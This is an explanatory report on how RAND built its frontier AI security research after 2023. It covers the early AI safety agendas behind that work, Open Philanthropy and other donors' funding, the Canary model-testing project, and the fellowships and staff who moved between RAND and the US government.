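# RAND's Research on Frontier AI Security since 2023

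## What RAND is and what AI safety researchers wanted studied

RAND is a nonprofit research institution in Santa Monica, California, that studies public policy for governments and other clients. Many people know it for its Cold War work on deterring nuclear attack. In 2023 it began a large research programme on the security of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its staff asked how AI companies could keep foreign spies from stealing their systems, whether those systems make it easier to plan a biological attack, and what governments should do before machines can match people at most intellectual work. Philanthropic gifts paid for much of this research. AI safety researchers, meaning people in universities, companies and charities who feared a catastrophe from advanced AI, had already raised versions of some of these questions, mostly in papers and forum posts for one another.

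A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models when its developer builds it. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than with baseline tools alone, usually the internet.

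### How RAND works

RAND, short for "research and development", started in 1946 as a US Army Air Forces project and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It has since expanded into health, education and social policy. Most of its funding still comes from contracts with the US government and military, according to Annenberg Classroom's *RAND Corporation*. RAND also lists state and local governments, allied governments, foundations, universities and private companies among its sponsors.

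Clients such as the Army commission and pay for most of RAND's projects. RAND also starts some projects itself, paying for them with gifts or an endowment it calls modest. It keeps this independently initiated research for subjects "either too new or too urgent to attract traditional client support". RAND says its research topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", so a foundation can also get a question studied. The topics that AI safety researchers and their funders wanted studied before 2023 are therefore relevant to what RAND went on to research.

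Much of the work for government runs through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which do long-term research for a US government sponsor. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes them as dependent on federal support but managed by contractors. They do research that neither the government nor the private sector could do as well alone, and each must keep up a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsoring agency. The United States has 41 of them. NCSES, the federal statistics office for science, reports in *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* that they spent $31.8 billion on research and development that fiscal year.

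An earlier Congressional Research Service edition (2020) divides FFRDCs into research laboratories, systems engineering centers, and study and analysis centers. RAND runs four FFRDCs, all of them study and analysis centers. They produce only advice, usually in reports. One serves the Department of Homeland Security. The others serve the Army, the Air Force, and the Office of the Secretary of War (formerly of Defense), which shares its center with the Joint Staff, the Navy and the Marine Corps.

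A government client expects that report to help with a decision. RAND's own examples are streamlining equipment purchases, keeping forces ready, saving money, assessing future risks and finding cost-effective security measures. An official defending a budget has little use for a list of open questions, so the report has to describe the problem in terms of things an agency controls and then say what the agency might do. RAND promises "sharp recommendations" but also says that it does not advocate for specific policies. These statements are consistent if advocacy means campaigning for an outcome and a recommendation means telling the reader which option the evidence favours. The two are hard to tell apart, especially when the study's funder already has a policy in mind.

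RAND's safeguards against that are mostly procedural. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) apply when a project starts, during the work and when reviewers read the finished product. RAND says experts inside and outside the institution peer-review its research, and its *Research Integrity* adds a commitment to avoid actual and apparent conflicts of interest. These checks apply more to how well a study answers its question than to who chose the question. RAND does some classified work for the government, but most of its research is unclassified and free on its website, so outsiders can read and challenge it.

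RAND had worked on AI long before 2023. It counts its early contributions to the field among its best-known achievements, along with its work on computing and the internet. In 2018, RAND's Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn published a paper on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. AI governance researchers noticed it quickly. Dafoe (2018) cited it twice that August in *AI Governance*, once to support the idea that AI could make an inadvertent nuclear war more likely even if no system malfunctioned and nobody misused one. The danger is that AI could shift the strategic balance before states have built up the understandings, norms and institutions to cope. Nuclear risk was a familiar subject for RAND, but protecting an AI company from theft was much further from its usual work.

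### Jason Matheny and the present leadership

Jason Matheny became RAND's sixth president on 5 July 2022, succeeding Michael Rich, who had led the institution since 2011 (RAND 2022). RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), a biography on file with a Senate committee, lists a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health, both from Johns Hopkins University. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says in its profile *Dr. Jason Matheny* that early in his career he worked at Oxford University, the World Bank, Princeton University and the Center for Biosecurity, and co-founded two biotechnology companies.

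He then directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies, and afterwards became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. According to ARLIS, a University of Maryland security research laboratory, he served in the Biden White House as deputy assistant to the president, coordinator of technology and security policy at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

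RAND's new president knew its customers because he had run a technology agency for the intelligence services and worked in the offices that reports like RAND's are meant to reach. He had also run a think tank. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first weeks, lists "Prevent technological disaster" as one of his three priorities for RAND. The others were making democracies more competitive and countering what RAND calls Truth Decay in American politics.

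RAND's *Leadership* lists Matheny as still president in mid-2026. A division called Global and Emerging Risks does most of the AI security work. Its former head, Jim Mitre, became RAND's chief research officer in January 2026, and RAND (2026) named Matan Chorev director on 12 March. Chorev had joined as deputy director a year before, from the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. Two of the division's centers deal mainly with AI. RAND lists Sella Nevo as director of the Center on AI, Security, and Technology and Joel Predd as director of the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

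### Preparing governments for AGI

An agenda item here means a question or task that AI safety researchers or funders publicly listed as needing work. Three agenda items later became lines of research at RAND. The first and broadest came from a 2017 talk by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He spoke in Boston at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The published summary of the talk states, "Urgent research is needed on AI grand strategy."

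*AI Governance*, dated 27 August 2018, expanded that line into about fifty pages of questions. Dafoe asks the reader to imagine that a leading AI laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could have superhuman abilities in strategic fields, such as cyber operations or intelligence analysis, within 6 to 24 months. Nobody knows which abilities will arrive first or how to build them safely. He asks what advice to give "AI labs, governments, NGOs, and publics" and what the world should have arranged beforehand.

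In this part of the agenda, he worried most about rivalry between states. He defined a technology race as one in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains, which gives competitors good reason to give up caution for speed. Careful testing before deployment may be close to a necessary condition for safe AI, but a hurried competitor will cut it. He therefore wanted research on how races start, whether they become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and how states might avoid or leave them.

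Dafoe also argued that an international agreement would be more likely if the parties saw large gains from cooperating, trusted one another, agreed on what compliance meant, could verify it quickly, risked little if another party cheated, and had little to gain from cheating themselves. AI fell short on most of these conditions. In 2018, though, he could still count the comparatively cooperative relationship between China and the West as a reason for hope.

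An official would find all this hard to use. Dafoe describes the document as an introduction for researchers that deliberately concentrates on extreme risks, and he tells readers not to expect strong advice about which work comes first. The agenda also covers more than AGI. Dafoe preferred the term "transformative AI", by which he meant advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. The agenda did have some readers in national security. Dafoe thanks Richard Danzig, among others, for comments and conversations. Danzig is a former Secretary of the Navy and is now a trustee emeritus of RAND.

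### Protecting developers from theft

Dafoe's agenda touches on secrecy in a short section about closing off AI research. If a close race raises the risk of catastrophe, he writes, it would arguably be better for the leaders "to take steps to prevent their capabilities from diffusing to others". He asks what legal tools a state could use to control AI companies and when it should step in. The section is mainly about openness, especially the practice of publishing results, and hardly discusses theft.

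They are the whole subject of *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 May 2022. Jeffrey Ladish worked on the security team at Anthropic, an AI developer, and Lennart Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the group Dafoe had directed at Oxford. Both wrote in a personal capacity.

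The researchers argue that AGI could cause human extinction, so whoever builds it should go slowly and test carefully. States will want it for military and economic reasons, and some of them employ the best hackers in the world. If those hackers break into a careful developer, a less careful group gets the technology, and every developer feels more pressure to hurry. The researchers conclude that keeping the hackers out lowers the risk of extinction. Ladish and Heim point out that governments need only believe AGI would give them an advantage for the argument to hold.

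They thought the job would be very hard. The paper describing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, and each developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the model. The developers also rely on a large amount of other people's software, including an operating system kernel of more than 20 million lines. People are an even weaker point than software. In 2020 hackers, who were probably teenagers, took over prominent Twitter accounts by manipulating a few employees. States also paid millions of dollars for Pegasus, a spying tool that could take over an iPhone without its owner touching anything.

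Ladish and Heim wrote that defending an AI project against ordinary criminals was "difficult but not extraordinarily difficult", while defending it against a state was extremely difficult. This is a rough scale of attackers, but the post doesn't develop it further. It recommends strong authentication, up-to-date software, training and background checks, but gives no standard for judging whether a company has done enough to stop a given attacker. One commenter, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, doubted that a private firm could stop a state at all and thought it would probably need another state's help. If so, the problem was partly one for governments to solve.

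On 17 April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser (2023) published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of measures he thought would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving that supports RAND's AI work, and sat on Anthropic's board. His fifth idea was to legally require that frontier models have "extra-stringent information security protections (including cyber, physical, and personnel security)" during and after training. His eighth was to "Fund defensive information security R&D". Both were meant to limit the unintended spread of dangerous models.

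Muehlhauser's fourth idea was to require a licence to develop frontier models, partly so that the security rules could be enforced. His first idea was export controls, and he suggested two ways to decide which models they should cover. They could apply to models with highly general capabilities above some threshold or, more simply, to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as the amount $1 billion could then buy.

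These texts came from a small circle whose members had persuaded one another of a shared list of priorities over about five years, so the texts' agreement is not independent support for that list. Ladish and Heim presented their post as a sequel to one that Muehlhauser had written with Claire Zabel in 2019, and they thanked him for his feedback. Dafoe thanked him too, and *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe 2018) lists the Open Philanthropy Project among the funders of Dafoe's group. The list could still be right, but not many readers who started from different assumptions had examined it yet.

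Muehlhauser said that the opinions in his part were his own and not his employer's, that none of the ideas were original to him, and that none were detailed enough for a government to carry out immediately. He invited readers with useful skills to fill in a form and help.

### Measuring biological misuse

The biological item has less precedent in these texts. Ladish and Heim rank biotechnology behind AGI among the technologies most likely to cause human extinction, but they treat it as a separate danger and do not discuss whether AI might help someone make a pathogen. Dafoe's table of contents has no heading for biology.

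Muehlhauser's sixth idea comes nearest. He wanted the law to require "extra-stringent safety testing and evaluation" of frontier models, some of it by an independent auditor. He does not say which dangers the auditor should test for or what a model's score should be compared with, and none of his twelve ideas mentions biology. A model that recites facts about a virus may be no more useful to an attacker than a library, so establishing uplift also requires finding out what people can do without the model. The published agendas contained little on this subject, but Matheny had a public health degree and had spent time at the Center for Biosecurity.

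## Who paid for the work and how RAND organised it

### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and published his list of policy ideas that same month, recommended the gift. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend it as he chose. According to Open Philanthropy, he used it to start a technology policy training programme, which pays for fellowships, and a research fund to inform policymakers about emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work at IARPA, at Georgetown and in the White House, and thought RAND could use the money to great effect.

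The next gift, $10.5 million in October, was almost twice as large. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists four uses for it: the training programme and the research fund again, RAND's graduate school, and a new research centre on China. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for the gifts that Open Philanthropy recommended and publishes its own notices of them. Three of its notices give the award dates for later gifts: *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

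| Award date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme, research fund, graduate school, China centre |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme and research fund |
| Probably July 2024 | $5 million | "Emerging Technology Initiatives" |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
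| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training programme, research fund, graduate school, China centre |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI models |
| No date published | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |

The July date for the $5 million gift is an inference. Open Philanthropy lists the gift under 2024 without a month, but when it announced the August gift, it said it had also supported RAND in July 2024, and no other gift in the table fits that date.

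The six gifts from April 2023 to May 2025 total $32 million. The September 2025 gift, which Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists under the grantmaker's new name, Coefficient Giving, brings the total for AI and emerging technology to $42 million. The biosecurity gift, which Open Philanthropy also left to Matheny's discretion, raises the overall total to $56 million.

These totals overstate what RAND spent on AI security research, because some of the money went to the graduate school and the China centre. The donors' notices don't list how much went to each.

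Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, provides a rough check on the gifts. It lists nine payments from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, worth $39.3 million in total. The gifts of $5.5 million, $10.5 million, $2.5 million and $5 million appear in full. The $6 million gift doesn't appear as a single payment, so Good Ventures may have paid it in instalments. A $10 million payment in 2023 matches none of the AI gifts and could be part of the biosecurity money. Good Ventures described all nine payments as "general support", so the filings alone don't show that any of them were connected to AI.

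The same profile lists $50 million in grants to RAND from 39 grantmakers between 2020 and 2024. The other 38 together gave about $10.7 million. These figures exclude RAND's government contracts, which are large enough that RAND as a whole could survive losing this donor, though its AI centres depend much more on gifts.

### Other donors and Canary

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for AI safety and related causes. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP). Of that, $22,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too. The fund had awarded $490,000 before the round ended.

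Twelve evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant organisation. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator, software turned the estimates into recommended amounts, and he could then adjust those amounts. The three evaluators on the Freedom Track recommended $749,000 for RAND, the six on the Main Track recommended $274,000, and the three on the Fairness Track recommended nothing. RAND received about 3 percent of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in that round. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in 2026, but the fund lists no grant to RAND for that year.

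A much larger sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the collaborative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and RAND to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, expected to receive about $17 million of this, which would leave about $21 million for RAND if no one else took a share.

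The Audacious Project's members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, and its other grantees in 2024 included Food4Education, the Global Methane Hub and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation. This suggests that RAND's AI work had found supporters outside the small circle that wrote the early agendas, but METR and RAND do not say which members paid for Canary. Grantable's profile includes one payment labelled for the project, $333,334 from the High Tide Foundation in 2024.

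METR tests whether a model can act as an autonomous agent, while RAND mostly studies how people could misuse one. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) names cyberattacks and biological attacks as the main examples of misuse. The two partners plan to develop better tests, run them on new models, and share the results with policymakers and other researchers. They want it to be possible by 2027 to rigorously evaluate the safety of any new AI system before its release.

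The Audacious Project compares this with aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, where independent evaluation is routine. Regulators in those industries can require it, but Canary's researchers need a developer's permission to examine a model before release. In RAND's *Canary*, Matheny calls the project the first at RAND to apply the institution's methods to frontier systems "while still in development", so pre-release access is central to the plan.

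According to the Audacious Project, METR and RAND keep their research free of political and commercial pressure. Philanthropic money helps, since a tester who doesn't live on fees from AI companies has less reason to worry about displeasing them. But a company that dislikes one set of results could still refuse access to its next model. The Audacious Project also says the partners have evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic and influenced decisions at several large AI companies. It gives no example of such a decision, and it was promoting a project it had just funded.

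Adding Tallinn's grant and RAND's likely share of the Audacious money to the $42 million gives about $64 million. The total could be closer to $54 million, because the September 2025 gift for Canary may have been part of the Audacious commitment. RAND also puts some of its discretionary research funds into Canary, and those funds may include earlier gifts.

### Gifts and contracts

In 2014 Good Ventures helped pay for a RAND study on legalising marijuana in Vermont, which the state was considering. A new state law required an official to report on the likely consequences by 15 January 2015. The law set some of the topics, such as the costs or savings to the state, but provided no money for the study. The official found $20,000, but Beau Kilmer, who led the RAND team, thought a useful report would cost at least $123,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains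 why Good Ventures agreed to pay the remaining $103,000.

Open Philanthropy explained its doubts: Vermont might not legalise marijuana at all, a cheaper researcher might write a report that was nearly as useful, and RAND's rates seemed "fairly high". It listed RAND's grant proposal among its sources and spoke to Kilmer again after the report came out. A donor paid most of the bill, but the study had a set subject, a deadline and an official who needed it.

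The April 2023 gift was more than fifty times as large. Open Philanthropy announced it in five sentences, which named no study, author or deadline. Matheny could spend the money however he chose, and RAND could choose the individual studies later. In a commissioned contract, by contrast, the client chooses the question RAND will answer.

RAND applies its quality standards to both donor-funded and commissioned research, so peer reviewers should read both equally carefully. A commissioned report also has a client who asked the question, often knows the subject well, and can complain if the answer isn't useful. Donor-funded researchers have to work out for themselves what officials need. But a government department may prefer an answer that protects its budget or supports a decision it has already made, and researchers who don't depend on its money can more easily give it a different one.

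Readers can usually learn less about who paid for a donor-funded report than about who paid for a contracted one, because a contract has a named client. RAND usually describes gifts more broadly. *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, for example, attributes the centre's funding to "income from operations and gifts from philanthropic supporters". RAND also publishes a full list of its funders, but that list and a statement like this aren't enough to match a particular donor to a particular study. Open Philanthropy's notices give large totals and broad purposes, so they don't show which studies the money paid for.

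### Which reports had a government client

RAND used gifts to fund its 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft. It used its own resources for its AGI crisis exercises, in which participants act out a government's response to an emergency. The AGI centre's "income from operations" presumably includes what RAND earns on its contracts, so some of that income may originally have come from governments. RAND chose the questions, so no government was the client.

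Governments commissioned two of the other main studies. The UK government ordered a trial of whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. The US Congress required an assessment of catastrophic risks, including AI, and RAND carried it out for the government.

The work on model weights and AGI was therefore written for officials who had not ordered it. These were also the two subjects that AI safety researchers had described most fully before 2023. The questions may have been too new for RAND's usual clients, or, equally, donors may have cared about them more than officials did. The funding records are not enough to choose between these explanations, because in either case gifts would have paid for the research before any department did.

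The difference also matters when judging whether a report had an effect. Someone in government was already expecting the catastrophic risk assessment. Nobody had ordered the model weights report, which made it easy to ignore, so the researchers had to persuade officials and companies to read it. Any later use of it is therefore better evidence that they had changed someone's mind.

### How the centres developed

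RAND does most of this research in its Global and Emerging Risks division, which began with two centres: TASP and the Meselson Center, whose work included biological threats. TASP was running by August 2024, when Matheny allocated the $6 million gift to it, and it was still the named recipient of Tallinn's grant in 2025. RAND then built the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) on the work of both centres.

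RAND lists eight research areas at CAST. The one on AI security covers both the protection of frontier models and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Another, which includes Canary, studies how AI might help people misuse biology. A third studies how society could detect and contain a dangerous outbreak, and a fourth studies "mirror life", a possible form of life made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in existing organisms. The other four are computing power, AI's demand for energy, legal and policy options, and developing AI analysts that could do CAST's own research faster and on a larger scale.

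Combining AI and biology in one centre helps researchers measure uplift. They need a biologist's knowledge of which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, but a biologist working alone might test an old model or use a new one badly.

The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI is separate from CAST. Its staff study how very capable AI could change relations between states and what governments should plan for now. This is close to the "AI grand strategy" that Allan Dafoe called for in 2017. Much of the earlier debate was about how to define AGI and when it will arrive. The center's researchers try to get past those arguments and ask what officials would have to deal with.

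CAST and Muehlhauser's list both cover information security, model testing and computing power. CAST's work on specific legal and policy options could also supply the detail his list lacked.

### Whether donors choose the topics

This resemblance is the main reason to think donors influenced what RAND studied. Muehlhauser published his preferred policies and recommended at least three of the gifts. His employer classed the AI gifts under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". RAND acknowledges that grantmakers' requests influence its topics. Critics made the connection in press reports about RAND's part in the 2023 US executive order on AI.

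A donor in this position could influence research without giving instructions. Open Philanthropy made seven awards for AI and emerging technology in less than two and a half years, so RAND's president could reasonably expect another if the last one had gone well. He would have known what kind of research the grantmaker valued. Muehlhauser also sat on Anthropic's board when he recommended the first gift, and the rules that RAND's researchers studied would apply to Anthropic and its competitors. This gave outsiders a fair reason to ask whether he had interfered with a study, though none of it is evidence that he did.

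RAND replies that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", and nothing in the grant records contradicts that. But the complaint is about which topics RAND studies, and neither this statement nor peer review covers that. Reviewers of a study on model theft aren't asked whether RAND should have spent the money on studying AI and unemployment instead. A donor who pays only for research on catastrophic risks will get more of it, even if every researcher is honest.

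Government clients shape RAND's research in the same way, on a much larger scale. The Army and the Air Force have paid for RAND's work for decades and have asked about their own concerns. Voters and legislators have some control over what a department studies, while a private foundation answers mostly to its own board. But a foundation can pay for research on a question that every department has neglected, which is a real benefit if the question turns out to be important.

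Matheny's own views make the donors' influence harder to measure, because he had made preventing technological disaster a priority for RAND before the first of these gifts. Open Philanthropy may simply have found a president who already agreed with it and given him the money to act. In that case, its most important decision was whom to fund, and it then had little need to influence individual studies.

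Some of the spending also went beyond the AI safety agenda, to a China centre and a graduate school. Neither was among Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, although both might help with his broader aims. A list of the proposals that RAND's research fund accepted and rejected would be better evidence. If the fund had often turned down good work on subjects Open Philanthropy cared little about, the case for donor influence would be much stronger.

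## Fellowships and the movement of staff into the US government

RAND spent part of Open Philanthropy's gifts on a technology policy training programme, which brought fellows to TASP. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, an early notice on an effective altruism opportunities board, gives the aim as developing "new generations of policy analysts and implementors". Most jobs implementing national security policy are in government, so RAND presumably expected some fellows to move there.

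### How the fellowship worked

Anyone from an undergraduate to a mid-career professional could apply. Fellows did their own research with a RAND mentor, full-time or part-time, in an office or from home. They could also spend up to a day a week on projects for RAND's clients. Fellowships usually lasted a year and could be extended for two more.

A later version of *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* lists the usual fellowship term as six months, renewable for up to three years. US fellows received between $40,000 and $200,000, plus help with health and dental insurance. Applicants had to be able to obtain a US or British security clearance. The board says an AI system wrote this version, so some details may be wrong.

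RAND promised independent research in these notices but listed no reports by fellows. Two biographies give some idea of who the fellows were. Christian Chung became a fellow after more than a decade in US intelligence agencies and was studying for a doctorate at Princeton, according to CNAS's *Christian Chung*. His subjects include competition over technology and AI's effect on strategic stability. Gaurav Sett trained as a computer scientist and went from the fellowship to a doctorate at RAND's graduate school, according to *Gaurav Sett*, a profile from the Institute for Progress, another think tank.

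None of the notices gives the number of fellows, and it can't be worked out from the grants. Open Philanthropy's $2.5 million gift of 2024 could have paid for between 12 and 62 years of fellows' time, assuming the stipends are annual and RAND spent the whole gift on them.

The fellowship outlasted TASP. *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a 2026 notice on the same board, offers almost identical terms at CAST, and RAND's *Site Map* still listed a CAST fellowship in August 2026. But by November, RAND's *Educational Opportunities* did not list it, and the centre's page that autumn advertised staff jobs instead. RAND may have stopped taking new fellows, or may only have stopped advertising the fellowship on those pages.

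RAND also hires staff on similar terms. In the summer of 2025, its job posting *AI Policy Research Resident* offered $115,400 to $246,600 for a one-year post, renewable for up to three years. RAND says the short term is meant "to create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change". Its posting *Technical AI Policy Associate* offered junior researchers the same length of contract, with pay starting at $47,100. CAST was still recruiting residents in May 2026, when the posting *AI Policy Resident* offered $110,900 to $183,300. Because these contracts are short, there is a steady supply of people who know the subject and will soon need another job.

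### Changing employers

Most of the moves that biographies confirm were from government to RAND. Jeff Alstott, TASP's founding director, had managed research programmes at IARPA and then worked on technology at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to SCAI's conference biography, *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025). He overlapped with Jason Matheny in the Biden White House and was at RAND by April 2023. In November 2026 RAND's *Staff* did not list him among CAST's leaders.

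Emma Borden worked in the Defense Department's policy office from 2021 to 2025, including as principal director for Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia. Before that, she worked for Democratic Senator Chris Coons. She is now associate director of RAND's AGI centre, according to CNAS's *Emma Borden*. Steph Guerra, who heads CAST's work on AI and biology, came from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Stephanie Guerra*. The change of administration in January 2025 left many officials looking for work outside government, so RAND may have found it unusually easy to recruit people such as Borden and Matan Chorev.

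The evidence for movement out of RAND is much weaker. In a job advertisement, RAND says that TASP alumni have taken "important roles" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress, the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. It also lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, companies that alumni in government might regulate. RAND gives no names, dates or numbers, and "alumni" could include anyone from a student who spent six months there to someone who ran a research team for two years.

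The AI institute's best-known leaders did not come from RAND. In 2024, the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, as the institute's head of AI safety. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Trump administration chose Chris Fall to run it. Fall had spent nearly four years at MITRE, another research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. RAND alumni may have held less senior posts at the institute.

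Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch employees, including researchers who join from RAND, from working on a particular matter in which they, their close family or an organisation they still serve has a financial interest. Under ethics regulations, new officials should also generally stay out of contracts, grants and other cases involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Former officials may never represent someone else before the government in a case with specific parties that they worked on substantially while in office. These rules would keep a former fellow from working on RAND's contracts, but would rarely stop them from drafting a regulation that RAND had recommended.

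### Borrowed staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets an agency borrow someone from a university or nonprofit, usually for up to two years, extendable by two more. The person keeps their existing job, and the agency and the home institution agree on who pays.

Matheny used the law before he came to RAND. While he was at the White House, between March 2021 and June 2022, he brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports from official records that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, but taxpayers covered Buchanan's time in the White House. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed every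 ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

Section 208 treats an employee on loan to the government as a federal employee. Because that person still works for the home institution, the institution's financial interests also count as potential conflicts. Someone on loan from RAND, for example, could not help decide whether RAND wins a contract. A donor's investments generally don't count. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but that alone would not bar a researcher whose home institution is supported by his foundation from working on matters that affect Anthropic. Critics of the system object mainly to this exclusion of donors' investments.

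Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation in July 2024. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required more than 100 actions, and the White House announced that agencies had finished them after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz concluded that the agencies must have relied on borrowed staff, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported, and he asked them for details. But existing employees could have done much of the work, so the gap between tasks and new hires can't test his claim. A count of IPA agreements would.

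The National Science Foundation (NSF) was among the agencies he wrote to, and Alstott had a role there. NSF's *Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO)*, a 2023 call for proposals, lists him as the responsible programme officer, and in 2025 SCAI listed him as both an NSF expert and TASP's founding director. The programme funded models that predict what a technology will be able to do and how investment might change that, work only distantly related to regulating AI companies. Neither document gives the legal form of his appointment, so he can't safely be counted as an IPA case. As a federal employee of any kind, he would have had to stay out of decisions on grants to RAND.

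### Advising from RAND

Most of RAND's contact with officials doesn't require staff to change jobs. The duties in RAND's *Research Lead*, a job notice for a post in AI security policy at CAST, include leading the centre's engagement with the White House, regulators and foreign governments. TASP also did what it called rapid-response work for officials and answered the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan.

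On 19 April 2023, Alstott emailed people at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, a detailed proposal for licensing the development of advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told them it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. Politico's Brendan Bordelon obtained the email and reported on it in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted discretion because the document wasn't final.

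Luke Muehlhauser had published his own call for licences two days before that email. Despite the close dates, Alstott and Muehlhauser were probably drawing on a proposal that already circulated among people they both knew, since 40 conversations take longer than two days and Muehlhauser had said that none of his ideas were original. A more serious problem is that the staffers received a policy proposal from a senior RAND researcher without the peer review that a RAND report would have had.

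Both RAND leaders also argued their case in public. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee in 2023, and Alstott testified that September to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI, especially biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Section 208 doesn't apply to advisers who hold no government post, so RAND has to police their conflicts of interest itself. In September 2023, Matheny became one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. RAND told Bordelon that it had reviewed the role and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". That answers a worry about profit, but it was still awkward for a think tank president to recommend rules for an industry while helping to oversee one of its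 companies. Matheny left the trust that December.

### The Horizon fellowship

Open Philanthropy also paid for fellows who could go straight into government offices, unlike RAND's own fellows, who worked at RAND and would have to find a government job later. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first class of the Horizon fellowship, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It announced 15 fellows in AI and biosecurity policy, who would work at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. RAND was one of the think tanks that hosted Horizon fellows.

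By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Others were at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, and one worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not handle subjects on which their funder has policy interests. The executive branch's conflict-of-interest law doesn't cover these fellows, because Congress has its own ethics rules. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

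Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen for beliefs about long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", which weakens his point about screening, though it also wrote that applicants needn't hold any particular worldview. Senators' offices said they supervised their fellows and made their own decisions. Young's fellow worked mostly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's mostly on the law subsidising US chip factories.

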